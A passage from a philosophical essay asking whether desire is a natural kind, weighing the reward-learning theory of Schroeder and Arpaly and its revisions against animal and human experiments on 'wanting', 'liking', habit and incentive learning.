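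In *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, Smith (1998) objected that a pleasure theory makes pleasure our only motive. Smithies replies that parents can take pleasure in caring for their children without doing it for the pleasure. A more serious worry is that pleasure may be what we feel when a desire is satisfied, as Wayne Davis and Schroeder hold. If so, pleasure is an effect of desire and cannot be what desire consists in.

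The value accounts have trouble with people who want what they think is bad. Hawkins's *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* (2008) discusses Gary Watson's example of an exhausted mother who, while bathing a baby that will not stop crying, has a momentary desire to drown it. She does not believe drowning the baby would be good. Oddie can say that it still appears good to her, just as two equal lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them. But toddlers and rats also want things, probably without having any concept of good. Hawkins answers that desire represents its object as good in some simpler way that doesn't require the concept.

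Gregory has to say something different, because he thinks desires are beliefs. He notes that desires often respond to evidence as beliefs do. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China and asks whether you want it, you think about the sights, the food and the weather. But Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, imagines Tom, who loves chocolate and is looking at a cake with a thick chocolate coating and a dry sponge. A scientist alters Tom so that chocolate will cause him pain and no pleasure, and tells him so. Tom now believes that the coating counts against eating the cake, but he still feels drawn to it. Gregory discusses a similar case, and says that a heroin addict who sees no reason to inject has a compulsion or drive rather than a desire. Shaw suspects special pleading, and it is hard to disagree in Tom's case, because his pull towards the cake felt like a desire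 a minute earlier and only his opinion of it has changed.

David Lewis raised a mathematical objection to the idea that desires are beliefs about what is good. Suppose that how much Nora wants to take a new job always equals the probability she gives to the job being good to take. In the decision theory Lewis used, how much she wants to take the job is how well she expects things to go if she takes it. Learning that she will take it does not change that expectation, because she already supposed she would take it when she formed the expectation. So learning this cannot change the probability she gives to the job being good to take.

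That can be true to begin with. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2 to taking the job and 1/2 to its being good, and treats the two as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Then a reliable friend tells her that she will take the job, or it would be good, or both. This leaves three equally likely combinations. The probability that the job would be good is now 2/3, but among the combinations in which she takes it, the probability is still 1/2. If she now learned that she will take the job, her belief that it would be good would fall from 2/3 to 1/2 while her desire stayed the same, so the two cannot stay equal throughout. Several philosophers have replied by reformulating the thesis, and the argument does not apply to Oddie's account, because an appearance is not a belief.

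Scanlon's account easily covers the Weather Watchers and wishes about the past, since we can dwell on things we can't affect. But it picks out only one kind of attention. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will notice news about the game and people discussing it, whether or not they give her a reason to want a win. Shaw adds that noticing reasons as reasons seems to require the concept of a reason, which young children lack.

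### Two senses of "desire"

Some of these disputes may be about the meaning of a word. Justin Gosling describes a man who spends the morning at work, longing for a walk in the country. He gets a note from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and needs company, and with a sinking heart he goes. Asked afterwards, he would say he hadn't wanted to go at all. But he was free to take the walk instead, so in another sense he must have wanted the visit more. In Parfit's example, someone planning a day out can say, without contradicting herself, that she doesn't want to do what she wants to do, because she wants to do what her friend wants.

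G. F. Schueler distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the philosophers' sense, any pro-attitude that moves someone to act is a desire, including an intention or a sense of duty. In the more ordinary sense, people often do things they have no desire to do, and Schueler calls desires in this sense "desires proper". Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, finds much the same distinction in a long list of authors. He describes desire in the narrower sense as being genuinely attracted to something, or finding it appealing.

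The distinction removes much of the disagreement, because Stalnaker and Smithies can both be right about all of the following cases. Radioman wants radios to be on in the broad sense but not the narrow one. The Weather Watchers want sunshine in the narrow sense, whether or not they also want it in the broad sense, and a wish that the past had been different is likewise a desire in the narrow sense. Feldman's dutiful man wants to do his duty only in the broad sense.

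It leaves other disputes unresolved. Tom's longing for the cake and a toddler's for a toy are desires in the narrow sense, and the pleasure, value and attention accounts still disagree about what makes them so. Some supporters of the action account would not accept the compromise either. Shaw cites Stalnaker and Smith as offering a view of what sets desires apart from other pro-attitudes, so on his reading they are also talking about the narrow class. Hawkins calls the broad use absurd, though extremely common.

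It is also unclear whether the two senses pick out two states. Heathwood mostly writes as if they do, but he says he could equally describe one state with two magnitudes, how much it influences the will and how strongly it stirs the feelings, either of which could be zero. He thinks the choice doesn't matter, and that may be true for his purpose, which is to say what makes a life go well. But for the question of whether desire is a natural kind, it matters a great deal whether the two magnitudes tend to rise and fall together. We could call a person's height and bank balance two magnitudes of one state, but we couldn't infer one from the other.

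### What the disagreement shows

Perhaps one of the accounts is right and the verdicts that conflict with it are mistakes. The best argument for this is that people's reactions to strange cases are poor evidence about what something is. Nobody in 1750 could have told Putnam's XYZ from water by looking at it, and there is no reason to expect us to do better with the Weather Watchers. Carolyn Morillo also points out that desires explain actions. When we say that Nora put the kettle on because she wanted tea, we seem to mention a cause, and we can look for that cause in the brain. Morillo and Schroeder both looked and settled on the same system, but Morillo concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure, while Schroeder concluded that they are a kind of learning. So even if there is a single cause, finding it does not by itself show which account is right.

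Alternatively, "desire" may cover several states, with each account true of some of them. Parfit's example is the best evidence, because the remark would be a contradiction if "want" meant the same thing throughout. Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, also notes that dictionaries record phrases like "the wheel wants greasing". He defends the view that wanting is always just lacking something one needs, for wheels and people alike, though he admits he is somewhat drawn to the idea that the word has several meanings.

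But an ambiguous word can still name a natural kind in one of its senses. "Crane" means both a bird and a machine, and the birds form a biological family. Variety within one sense doesn't rule out a natural kind either. Oddie treats craving, yearning and wishing as different forms of a single state, desire, much as scarlet and crimson are both forms of red.

The cluster account offers a third explanation, and its main attraction is that it predicts the disagreement. Radioman has only one of the usual marks of desire and the Weather Watchers lack only one, which would explain why he seems a poor example of wanting and they seem a fairly good one. The account also makes better sense of a desire's strength. When a mother is wide awake, she may be quicker to help her daughter than when she is sleepy, and the thought of a dog bite may upset her more than the thought of chicken pox, even if she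 thinks them about equally harmful. If her desire were only a readiness to act, or only a feeling, we would have to say that how much she wants her daughter to be well keeps changing, which would be odd.

However, Boyd required a mechanism that keeps the marks together, and the cluster account does not supply one. The account also relies on the marks usually occurring together, which invented cases can't establish. Gosling's reluctant visit is more useful here than Radioman because such visits are common.

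Someone who thinks that desire is several states can agree that their marks often occur together. The disagreement is about whether the marks have a common cause, and an experiment could help settle it. If a drug that dulled people's pleasure in food also made them less willing to work for food and less inclined to think about it, that would suggest a common cause. If only the pleasure changed, psychologists would have some reason to explain the pleasure and the willingness to work separately, whatever they called them.

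## The case that desire is one kind: the reward theory

Timothy Schroeder thinks neuroscientists have already found a common cause for the marks of desire. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he argued that the brain's reward system causes both our motivation to get what we want and our pleasure in getting it. He later developed the theory with the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, and their book *In Praise of Desire* (2014) calls intrinsic desires a natural kind. In their view, intrinsic desires are brain states that commonly cause impulses to act, feelings and shifts of attention, but could exist without causing any of them.

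Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Desire is whatever normally causes the effects we associate with it, chiefly action and pleasure.
2. In people and other mammals, one system causes these effects, and it is the reward system.
3. This system's own work is to drive a certain kind of learning. Action and pleasure are further effects of it.
4. So to want something for its own sake is to have a brain that treats it as a reward, meaning that representing it as so drives this learning.

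The first premise applies natural kindism, the method Griffiths used to argue that emotion is not a natural kind. On this view, desire's power to move and please us is like the wetness of water, which helps us identify water but does not define it.

The third premise separates Schroeder from Morillo, who held that the activity of the reward system is identical to pleasure. Drugs and electrodes that stimulate the system cause pleasure, but this is consistent with both views. In Schroeder's favour, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites drugs that cause pleasure without acting on the system, and rats that still enjoy tastes after losing it. This evidence also complicates his own view, because it shows that some pleasure has another cause, but his wording allows for that. In *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (2005), the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, blogging as Neil the Ethical Werewolf,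 quotes him as calling the neural basis of reward "the normal cause of pleasure and an important cause of motivation", which doesn't imply that it is the only cause of either.

Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate the theory with Juan, an inexperienced dancer. He steps back to match his partner, the partner smiles, and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to take that step again. According to the theory, he wanted the smile, or something it meant to him, such as his partner's approval. Sinhababu adds that rewards train perception as well as behaviour. Most sighted people who touch the Braille in a lift cannot feel how the dots are arranged, but blind readers can, because reading a word correctly has so often got them what they wanted.

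The theory is about standing desires. Schroeder compares such a desire to a light bulb wired to a switch. The bulb is there whether or not anyone presses the switch, and the connection between the parts is what matters. On this theory, as on the cluster account, a desire can keep its strength while its effects vary, as they do when a mother is sleepy.

According to this theory, Radioman does not want radios to be on if he is merely disposed to switch them on. The Weather Watchers do want sunshine, provided that their minds learn from it in the right way, even if they feel nothing about the weather. Many people find this hard to believe. Schroeder acknowledges the problem in his Stanford entry on desire (listed in his *Curriculum Vitae*), which ranks learning theories as the least credible of all before we look at any evidence. His case therefore depends on the neuroscience.

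### The learning signal

Suppose a light comes on and, a moment later, a monkey gets juice worth 1 unit of reward. Let V be the reward its brain predicts once the light is on. When the juice arrives, the prediction error is 1 − V, and the brain raises V by half of this error. V starts at 0, so the first juice produces an error of 1, and V rises to 0.5. The second produces an error of 0.5, and V rises to 0.75. The third produces an error of only 0.25.

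The light also comes to produce an error. The monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so its brain predicts nothing beforehand, and then the prediction jumps to V. To include this jump, we need a fuller formula:

error = reward received now + new prediction of later reward − old prediction

When the light comes on, there is no reward yet and the prediction goes from 0 to V, so the error is 0 + V − 0 = V. When the juice arrives, the reward is 1 and no further reward is predicted, so the error is 1 + 0 − V.

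| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The two errors always add up to 1, so the signal moves from the juice to the light as the monkey learns. By the fourth trial V is 0.875. If the experimenter withholds the juice on that trial, the error at the moment the juice was due is −0.875.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe monkey dopamine neurons that behave in much this way. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light appeared, and then received juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its normal rate when the juice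 should have come, more than a second after the light. Nothing happened at that moment to trigger the drop, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due.

The formula comes from the temporal difference algorithm, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s and which engineers use to make machines learn. The full version also gives less weight to later rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, juice that would be worth 1 now is worth 0.81 when it is two steps away. The same rule explains a result called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food and experimenters then add a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

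Later work has largely supported this account of the neurons. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites about two dozen papers on monkeys for the conclusion that short bursts of dopamine activity reflect reward prediction errors. But these neurons also respond to novelty and uncertainty, according to a review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The review also mentions a study in which 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons fired in response to unpleasant events such as pain, at least while the animal had some prospect of controlling them.

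A recent experiment with rats raises a further difficulty for the reward theory. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, six rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, and their dopamine response to the second cue shrank as it became predictable. When the experimenters unexpectedly swapped the second cues of two such pairs, the response returned, although no reward was involved. If every dopamine error of this sort indicated a desire, these rats would have wanted, or wanted to avoid, a change in which neutral cue followed which.

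Schroeder could reply that the reward system is whatever computes reward, and that the dopamine circuit also computes other things. That seems reasonable, but it weakens the second premise. If the circuit computes several things, its influence on both action and pleasure does not show that computing reward is what links them.

### From a common cause to a kind

Arpaly and Schroeder offer as evidence that patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, lose their motivation to act. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *In Praise of Desire* adds a more extreme case. Rats genetically engineered to have no working dopamine system will starve to death unless someone feeds them or stimulates them with caffeine.

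The reviewer doubts that this shows where desires are. Perhaps every desire has to go through the dopamine system to produce action, but only some desires are located there. In the same way, a power cut stops both a radio and a washing machine, but music and laundry aren't states of the power supply. Other desires might come from judgements about what would be best, even if it would be unrewarding. The reviewer thinks such desires could explain self-control, which neuroscientists usually attribute to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. If all intrinsic desires were alike and in the same place, it would be puzzling that self-control can support some of them but not others.

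Arpaly and Schroeder might answer that people only exercise self-control when they want to. The reviewer replies that we may need self-control because the desire has gone by the time we have to act. Neither side has decisive evidence. It would count against the theory if researchers found something that people reliably pursue for its own sake, such as keeping promises, but that produces no learning signal when they achieve it. The missing signal would count only if the theory predicted one in that situation, since even juice produces none once a monkey fully expects it.

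That last fact is a problem for Schroeder's account of pleasure. He holds that pleasure represents a rise in the satisfaction of our desires above what we expected, and that the brain gets this information from the dopamine signal. In the example above, the error when the juice arrives is 1/512 by the tenth trial. If the monkey's pleasure in the juice followed the error, it would have almost disappeared by then. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* makes the general point that fully expected pleasures and pleasantly relaxed moods don't fit this account well. Schroeder could drop the theory of pleasure and keep the theory of desire, but he would still need to explain how the reward system causes pleasures we expect.

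The same review argues that Schroeder conflates two senses of "reward". In ordinary speech, a reward is something we are given for what we have done, and it changes our behaviour because we expect more of the same. The technical sense requires no such expectation. Schroeder reasons that to get a reward is to get something we desire, so a theory of reinforcement that explains what reward is will also explain what desire is. This reasoning works only if "reward" has the same meaning throughout. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the argument from a common cause, which doesn't use the word in its ordinary sense.

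Food is a stranger problem because how much we want it depends on how hungry we are, and Schroeder is looking for stable desires. He concludes that we want food only as a means to keeping our blood sugar, salt and so on at the right levels. The reviewer doubts that this is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. The conclusion is also awkward because experimenters mostly use food and drink as rewards.

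### Pober's revision

Arpaly and Schroeder base desire on the reward that the reward system receives. Pober's revision, which the journal *Erkenntnis* accepted in 2024, bases it on predicted reward, so that to desire something is for your reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. The corresponding standing state is a readiness to respond to signs of that thing, as the trained monkey's brain responds to the light.

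Pober argues for the change with two examples. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and he finds it far too sweet. In the formula, Marge's system predicted 0 and received, say, 1, while Homer's predicted 1 and received 0. The original theory appears to imply that Marge had wanted frog legs all along and that Homer did not want his Milky Way. Pober thinks it is more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire at the party and that Homer wanted the bar very much until he bit into it.

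Pober acknowledges that Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge may always have wanted things that taste like chicken, without knowing that frog legs do. Homer, on this reply, wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Their theory can also allow that Homer wanted the bar itself in some cases where it disappointed him. If the bar had given him a reward of 0.3, the error would have been −0.7, but he would still have received some reward. Pober avoids this by supposing that Homer got no reward at all, and he does not rest his theory on these reactions anyway.

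Pober's main argument is about timing. A desire makes us try to get something, so it has to be active before we get it. The received reward becomes active only when the juice arrives, which is too late to explain why the monkey reached for the lever. The predicted reward rises as soon as the light comes on. Pober concludes that the occurrent desire, the one active in the monkey at that moment, must be activity in the predictive part of the system. The standing desire must then belong to the same part, because an occurrent desire is a standing desire that has become active.

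This is convincing about occurrent desires but less so about standing ones. Whatever makes juice rewarding to the monkey was there before the light came on, and explains why the prediction rose over the first few trials. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the standing desire causes the occurrent one, as a love of music might cause someone to long for a particular concert, and that the occurrent desire is a separate state rather than a more active form of the standing one.

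Their own objection to a view like Pober's is that predictions are true or false, and desires are neither. Pober replies, following the philosopher Bence Nanay, that beliefs and desires can have the same content and differ in what we should do with them. Suppose you both believe and want that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. If you wake up to a grey sky, you should give up the belief, but if you have a machine that controls the weather, you should use it to satisfy the desire.

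But the reward system revises its predictions as we revise beliefs. After Homer's bad Milky Way, his system lowers its prediction to fit what happened, from 1 to 0.5 if it corrects half of the error. Pober could answer that desires also fade after disappointments, and that the same prediction moves Homer to unwrap the bar. But then the prediction has both directions of fit, and we need a reason to call it a desire rather than a belief about reward that also moves us.

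A related problem concerns the strength of desires. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, dopamine neurons respond more to a cue when the reward is larger and when it is more probable, and they do not distinguish an even chance of a large drink from a certain drink half that size. Yet we can badly want things we think unlikely, as when a prisoner longs for a pardon he gives one chance in a hundred. So Pober needs the strength of a desire to depend on how rewarding something would be if we got it, not on the expected value these neurons signal. He notes that the brain may represent value and uncertainty separately, which would give him what he needs.

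The choice between the two versions affects how we judge addicts. Arpaly and Schroeder compare a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with one who does so to watch a football match. We blame both, but perhaps the first a little less. They explain that addictive drugs inflate the predicted reward but not the received one, so addicts act more forcefully than their desire for the drug alone would make them. If Pober is right, the inflated prediction is the desire, and this excuse fails, though addicts may have others. Both sides rely on research by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who offer a third interpretation of it, based on the pull that cues for a reward exert.

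### The Unconditionable and the Creatures of Habit

Sinhababu accepts, for the sake of argument, that the reward system explains motivation and pleasure in people. He then imagines creatures in which learning and motivation do not occur together, as counterparts to Putnam's XYZ.

The Unconditionable are born able to do everything that we have to learn. Rewards cannot strengthen or weaken any of their dispositions. But they have a state that works much as our desires do. If one of them is in this state towards some outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, it performs the action. It is happy if it succeeds and disappointed if it fails. According to Schroeder's theory, the Unconditionable have no desires.

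The Creatures of Habit have a reward system like ours, but they only twitch. When a twitch happens to come just before something their brains treat as a reward, they make that twitch more often. They never do anything because they believe it will bring about a result. Schroeder's theory implies that they have desires. Sinhababu thinks the theory is wrong about both cases, and concludes that "desire wears its essence on its sleeve," meaning that causing action and pleasure is part of what desire is.

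One could reply that these reactions are no better than the judgement, in 1750, that XYZ is water. Sinhababu says he doesn't share Putnam's view about water either, so part of his disagreement with Schroeder is about natural kinds in general. But the two cases differ, because we could bargain with the Unconditionable, offer them what they were after and let them down, and it would make no difference to any of this whether their brains could learn from reward. It is hard to see what we would gain by denying that they want things.

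A reader of Sinhababu's post compares the theory to a kind of chauvinism. Suppose psychologists found that all humans commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting black more strongly the longer a roulette wheel keeps landing on red. It would be absurd to conclude that creatures who were otherwise like us but did not make this mistake had no beliefs. Denying desires to the Unconditionable because they cannot learn from reward seems similar, although learning from reward plays a much larger part in our lives than the gambler's fallacy would.

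Another reader, commenting on Sinhababu's next post, questions whether the Unconditionable are possible. The reader argues that disappointment is the process by which a brain weakens its association between an action and an expected result that didn't follow, so a creature that couldn't learn couldn't be disappointed. This might be true of human disappointment. But a feeling that accompanies learning need not be the learning itself, so a creature might have the feeling without the learning.

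The Creatures of Habit are a problem for Pober too, since they could have predictions of reward that never lead to action. Unlike Schroeder, he could deny that they have desires, because he prefers to define desires as the typical causes of their familiar effects, and in these creatures the predictions do not typically cause intentional action. But that reply makes the link with action part of the definition, which is close to what Sinhababu wanted.

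Sinhababu's own definition has run into similar disagreements. In *What desire is*, Sinhababu (2005) proposes that a desire must both motivate us and cause some pleasure or displeasure, for example when we imagine getting what we want. He describes the Neutrals, who behave exactly like us but feel neither pleasure nor displeasure. A Neutral father rushes to stop his baby from crawling into the road, without any unpleasant fear. Sinhababu says the father has no desire to save the baby. One reader did not share this intuition and offered the Listful, who enjoy the thought of things but never do anything to get them. Sinhababu thought they clearly lack desires, though he admitted that the Neutrals were a harder case and that "desire" might express two concepts.

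The reader who raised the charge of chauvinism also made a more useful point about Sinhababu's assumption that desire must have a hidden essence to be a natural kind. If a natural kind is a category that supports laws and predictions, its essence doesn't have to be hidden. Sinhababu could then be right about both sorts of creature, and desire could still be a natural kind.

This suggests a more modest use for Schroeder's evidence. In mammals, the reward system might be the mechanism that Boyd requires and the cluster account of desire left out. On this view, the tendencies to pursue things, enjoy them and learn from them usually go together in people, monkeys and rats because one system contributes to them all. This view doesn't imply that creatures without a reward system want nothing. The evidence supports it better than the claim that desire is the reward system, though the view still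 depends on how much that system contributes to pleasure.

### Whether the theory covers only animals like us

If desire is a state of the dopamine circuit, nothing without such a circuit has desires. Pober and Schroeder avoid this consequence by defining the reward system by its function. Schultz and colleagues mention models that use the prediction error to explain the choices of bees as well as people. They also point out that engineered systems face the same problem as animals, except that the designer's goals determine what counts as a reward.

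Described this way, the theory may cover too much. A few lines of code could carry out the juice calculation, with a stored prediction that moves halfway towards each reward, but it would be odd to say the program wants juice. Schroeder can answer that desiring something requires a capacity to represent it, and the program contains only a number that its author has labelled "juice". But a robot that learned by the same rule and could recognise juice with a camera would be much harder to exclude.

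Suppose that such a robot does satisfy the definition. We could expect it to show blocking, and to shift its response from the juice to the light, because these follow from the learning rule. We could not expect it to enjoy the juice. We link pleasure to reward learning in mammals because one brain system seems to contribute to both, and nobody has found such a connection in the robot. We also could not be sure that it would make any effort to get juice, since its designer might have given it a learning system with no control over its wheels, like a Creature of Habit. And if an engineer switched off the learning once the robot had become good at finding juice, then by Schroeder's definition it would no longer want juice, even though it might go on finding it for years.

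## The case that desire is several kinds: evidence from animals and people

Experimenters have found that learning about a reward, enjoying it and working for it can be separated in rats and, less often, in people. Some philosophers conclude that "desire" is one word for several kinds of state, which are usually directed at the same things.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Psychologists have usually judged how much a rat enjoys a food by how much of it the rat eats or how hard the rat works for it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, object that these measures cannot distinguish enjoyment from motivation. They looked at the rat's face instead. Rats stick out their tongues when they taste sugar and gape when they taste bitter quinine, and newborn babies also make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes. An experimenter can run the liquid into the rat's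 mouth through a tube, so the rat reacts without having to seek anything.

Berridge and Robinson call what these reactions measure "liking". They call the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour "wanting", or incentive salience. The quotation marks signal that neither has to be conscious and that "wanting" is narrower than wanting in the ordinary sense.

Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Such rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they usually starve even when food is in front of them. To be sure that "wanting" had gone, Berridge and Robinson analysed only the 12 rats that ate nothing by themselves throughout the tests, which ended 17 days after surgery. These rats had lost an average of 90 per cent of the dopamine in one brain region, the neostriatum, and 74 per cent in another, the nucleus accumbens. Three had lost more than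 99 per cent in both. Yet the 12 rats reacted to sugar as positively as undamaged rats did, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one.

Berridge and Robinson tested whether the tongue movements were only reflexes. Rats still make them after surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem, but those rats cannot learn to dislike a taste. So the researchers gave eight of the dopamine-depleted rats a new sweet drink three times, each time followed by an injection that made them ill. By the fourth taste, these rats gaped and shook their heads as much as undamaged rats given the same drink and injections, so their forebrains were evidently still evaluating the drink.

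The result is also awkward for Schroeder's view that the dopamine system's own function is to learn from reward, because these rats learned a new dislike with hardly any dopamine. But Berridge and Robinson did not test whether the rats could also learn a new like, and left that question open.

"Wanting" can also increase without "liking". Electrically stimulating a brain region called the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat avidly, but Berridge and Valenstein found that it did not make them react to food more positively. If anything, the rats showed more disgust. In a draft paper, *Liking versus Wanting*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes some comparable evidence from people. In old experiments, patients could press a button to stimulate an area deep in their own brains. They pressed it almost continually, but showed little sign of enjoyment and mainly reported an urge to press it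 again.

Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, explain addiction as an excessive growth of "wanting". They hold that "wanting" depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, while "liking" depends on smaller, more fragile systems that do not need dopamine. If they are right, the dopamine circuit cannot be what links pleasure to pursuit in mammals. Something else might link them, since morphine, like natural hunger, makes rats both eat more and enjoy food more.

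### A cue for salt

Berridge later worked with Mike Robinson (not the Terry Robinson of the earlier papers) on an experiment that separates "wanting" from what an animal has learned about a reward. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), they trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the wall. When one lever appeared, a solution about three times as salty as seawater soon ran into the rat's mouth. Another lever was followed by sugar water, and the third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

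One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage. These rats had never been short of salt. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt, and the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared. They were no more interested than before in the lever that predicted nothing.

The learning rule behind the reward theory does not predict this. If the rats' brains had given the lever a value of −1, that value should have changed only when something better than −1 followed the lever, and nothing had yet. Robinson and Berridge propose that the brain adjusts the learned value to the state of the body at the moment the cue appears. Leaving out later rewards, their formula is:

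"wanting" now = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) is 1 if the body is in the same state as during training, and rises with need. Since log 1 is 0, the lever at first keeps its value of −1. If κ rises to 10, its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so the lever's value rises to about 1.3. The formula adds log κ because multiplying −1 by 10 would make the lever more repulsive.

The formula describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it. The same κ would have raised the third lever's value from 0 to 2.3, yet the rats ignored that lever. So each cue needs its own κ, and something has to link the salt lever to the need for salt. Robinson and Berridge say this link is a memory of the taste itself rather than of how bad it was.

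Over 80 per cent of the rats also made "liking" faces at the salt lever before tasting any salt. The experiment therefore shows that "wanting" can occur without any history of reward, but not that it can occur without "liking". *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports that a need for salt intensifies both "wanting" and "liking".

How dopamine neurons respond also depends on the body's needs. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt normally pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but after salt loss it produced bigger peaks than sugar had. Defenders of a single learning system can cite *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which reproduces such responses by adding a measure of how far the body is from its proper balance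 to an ordinary reward-learning model. This explains well why salt tastes rewarding to a rat that needs it, but it is less clear whether it explains why Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever before they had tasted anything.

### Goal-directed action and habit

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because it wants the food, or simply because the sight of the lever triggers the movement. Adams and Dickinson tested which in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They taught hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of the rats ill after eating pellets, until they ate fewer. Other rats had the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times. When all the rats got the lever back, with no pellets, the rats that had become ill after eating pellets pressed it less than the others.

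Because no pellets came during the test, the rat could not learn then that pressing led to something bad. It had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. If training had only strengthened a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, the illness would not have affected its pressing. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation. They call an action goal-directed if it passes the test and a habit if it fails.

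The same rats can move from goal-directed action to habit. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that rats with moderate training press a lever less for food they no longer want, but rats with extensive training keep pressing. Brain damage can also affect goal-directed action and habit separately.

This change has been much harder to produce in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let each person eat one snack until they were full. People who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack than those who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues then reported five failures to find such an effect, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. In another of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, some with 6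 practice trials and others with 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The extra practice did not make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments that used a different test, in which pressing a key stopped making the reward more likely. People who had trained for three days slowed down as much as people with less training. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports that two laboratory tests of habit gave different results, and that researchers have no agreed standard for how much training a habit needs. The positive results may also be misleading. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues,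 2026) shows that goal-directed actions look like habits if the experimenter does not devalue the outcome thoroughly. For example, someone who would still enjoy a few more crisps may keep pressing the key to get them, not out of habit.

People obviously have habits, so these failures probably have more to do with the experiments than with human nature. But even the results from rats are weak evidence that there are two kinds of desire. A rat that presses for pellets it would refuse to eat has stopped acting on a desire for them, rather than acquired a second kind of desire for them. The research shows that we cannot infer a creature's desires directly from what it repeatedly does, and most defenders of the action account would accept that.

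### Hunger and the lever

Adams and Dickinson's rats tasted the pellets several times while they were learning to dislike them. Balleine and Dickinson later found that this repeated tasting was important. They let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar water and then made them ill once. When the rats next had the lever, they pressed it as much as before unless they had tasted the sugar water again in the meantime. Balleine and Dickinson call it incentive learning when an animal discovers, by consuming something, that its value has changed.

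Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, which the blog post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* retells. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He didn't feel sick until he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some watermelon in his mouth.

Hunger works the same way. *Animal emotion* describes how Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for foods they had never eaten. He then made some of them hungry and tested them all with a lever that no longer delivered food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Only rats that had already eaten the food while hungry pressed more. The review *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports the same for thirst. Rats trained to press for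 sugar water while hungry did not press more for it when thirsty until they had drunk some while thirsty.

Balleine's rats also had to push open a flap to reach the food, and the flap told a different story. These are the results for rats that had never eaten the food in their new state:

| State in training | State in test | Pressing the lever | Opening the flap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | Often | Rarely |
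| Full | Hungry | Seldom | Often |

If we judged by the lever, we would say that the full rats wanted food and the hungry ones did not, but the flap would lead us to the opposite conclusion.

One explanation is that the flap was nearer to the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) tested this in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* by removing the flap and making 16 thirsty rats perform two actions in order. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half did the reverse. After one session with sugar water, the experimenters made eight of the rats ill immediately and the other eight ill six hours later, which was too late for them to connect the illness with the drink. The next day, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as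 much. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after the illness also performed the first action less.

Robert Rescorla's results had seemed to refute all this. His rats became less willing to perform an action after a single illness, without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that Rescorla's apparatus had no flap, so his rats used the levers and chains right before getting the food. This is a good reply, because they had also found that hunger directly affected lever-pressing when they removed the flap from their own apparatus.

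### Is hunger a desire?

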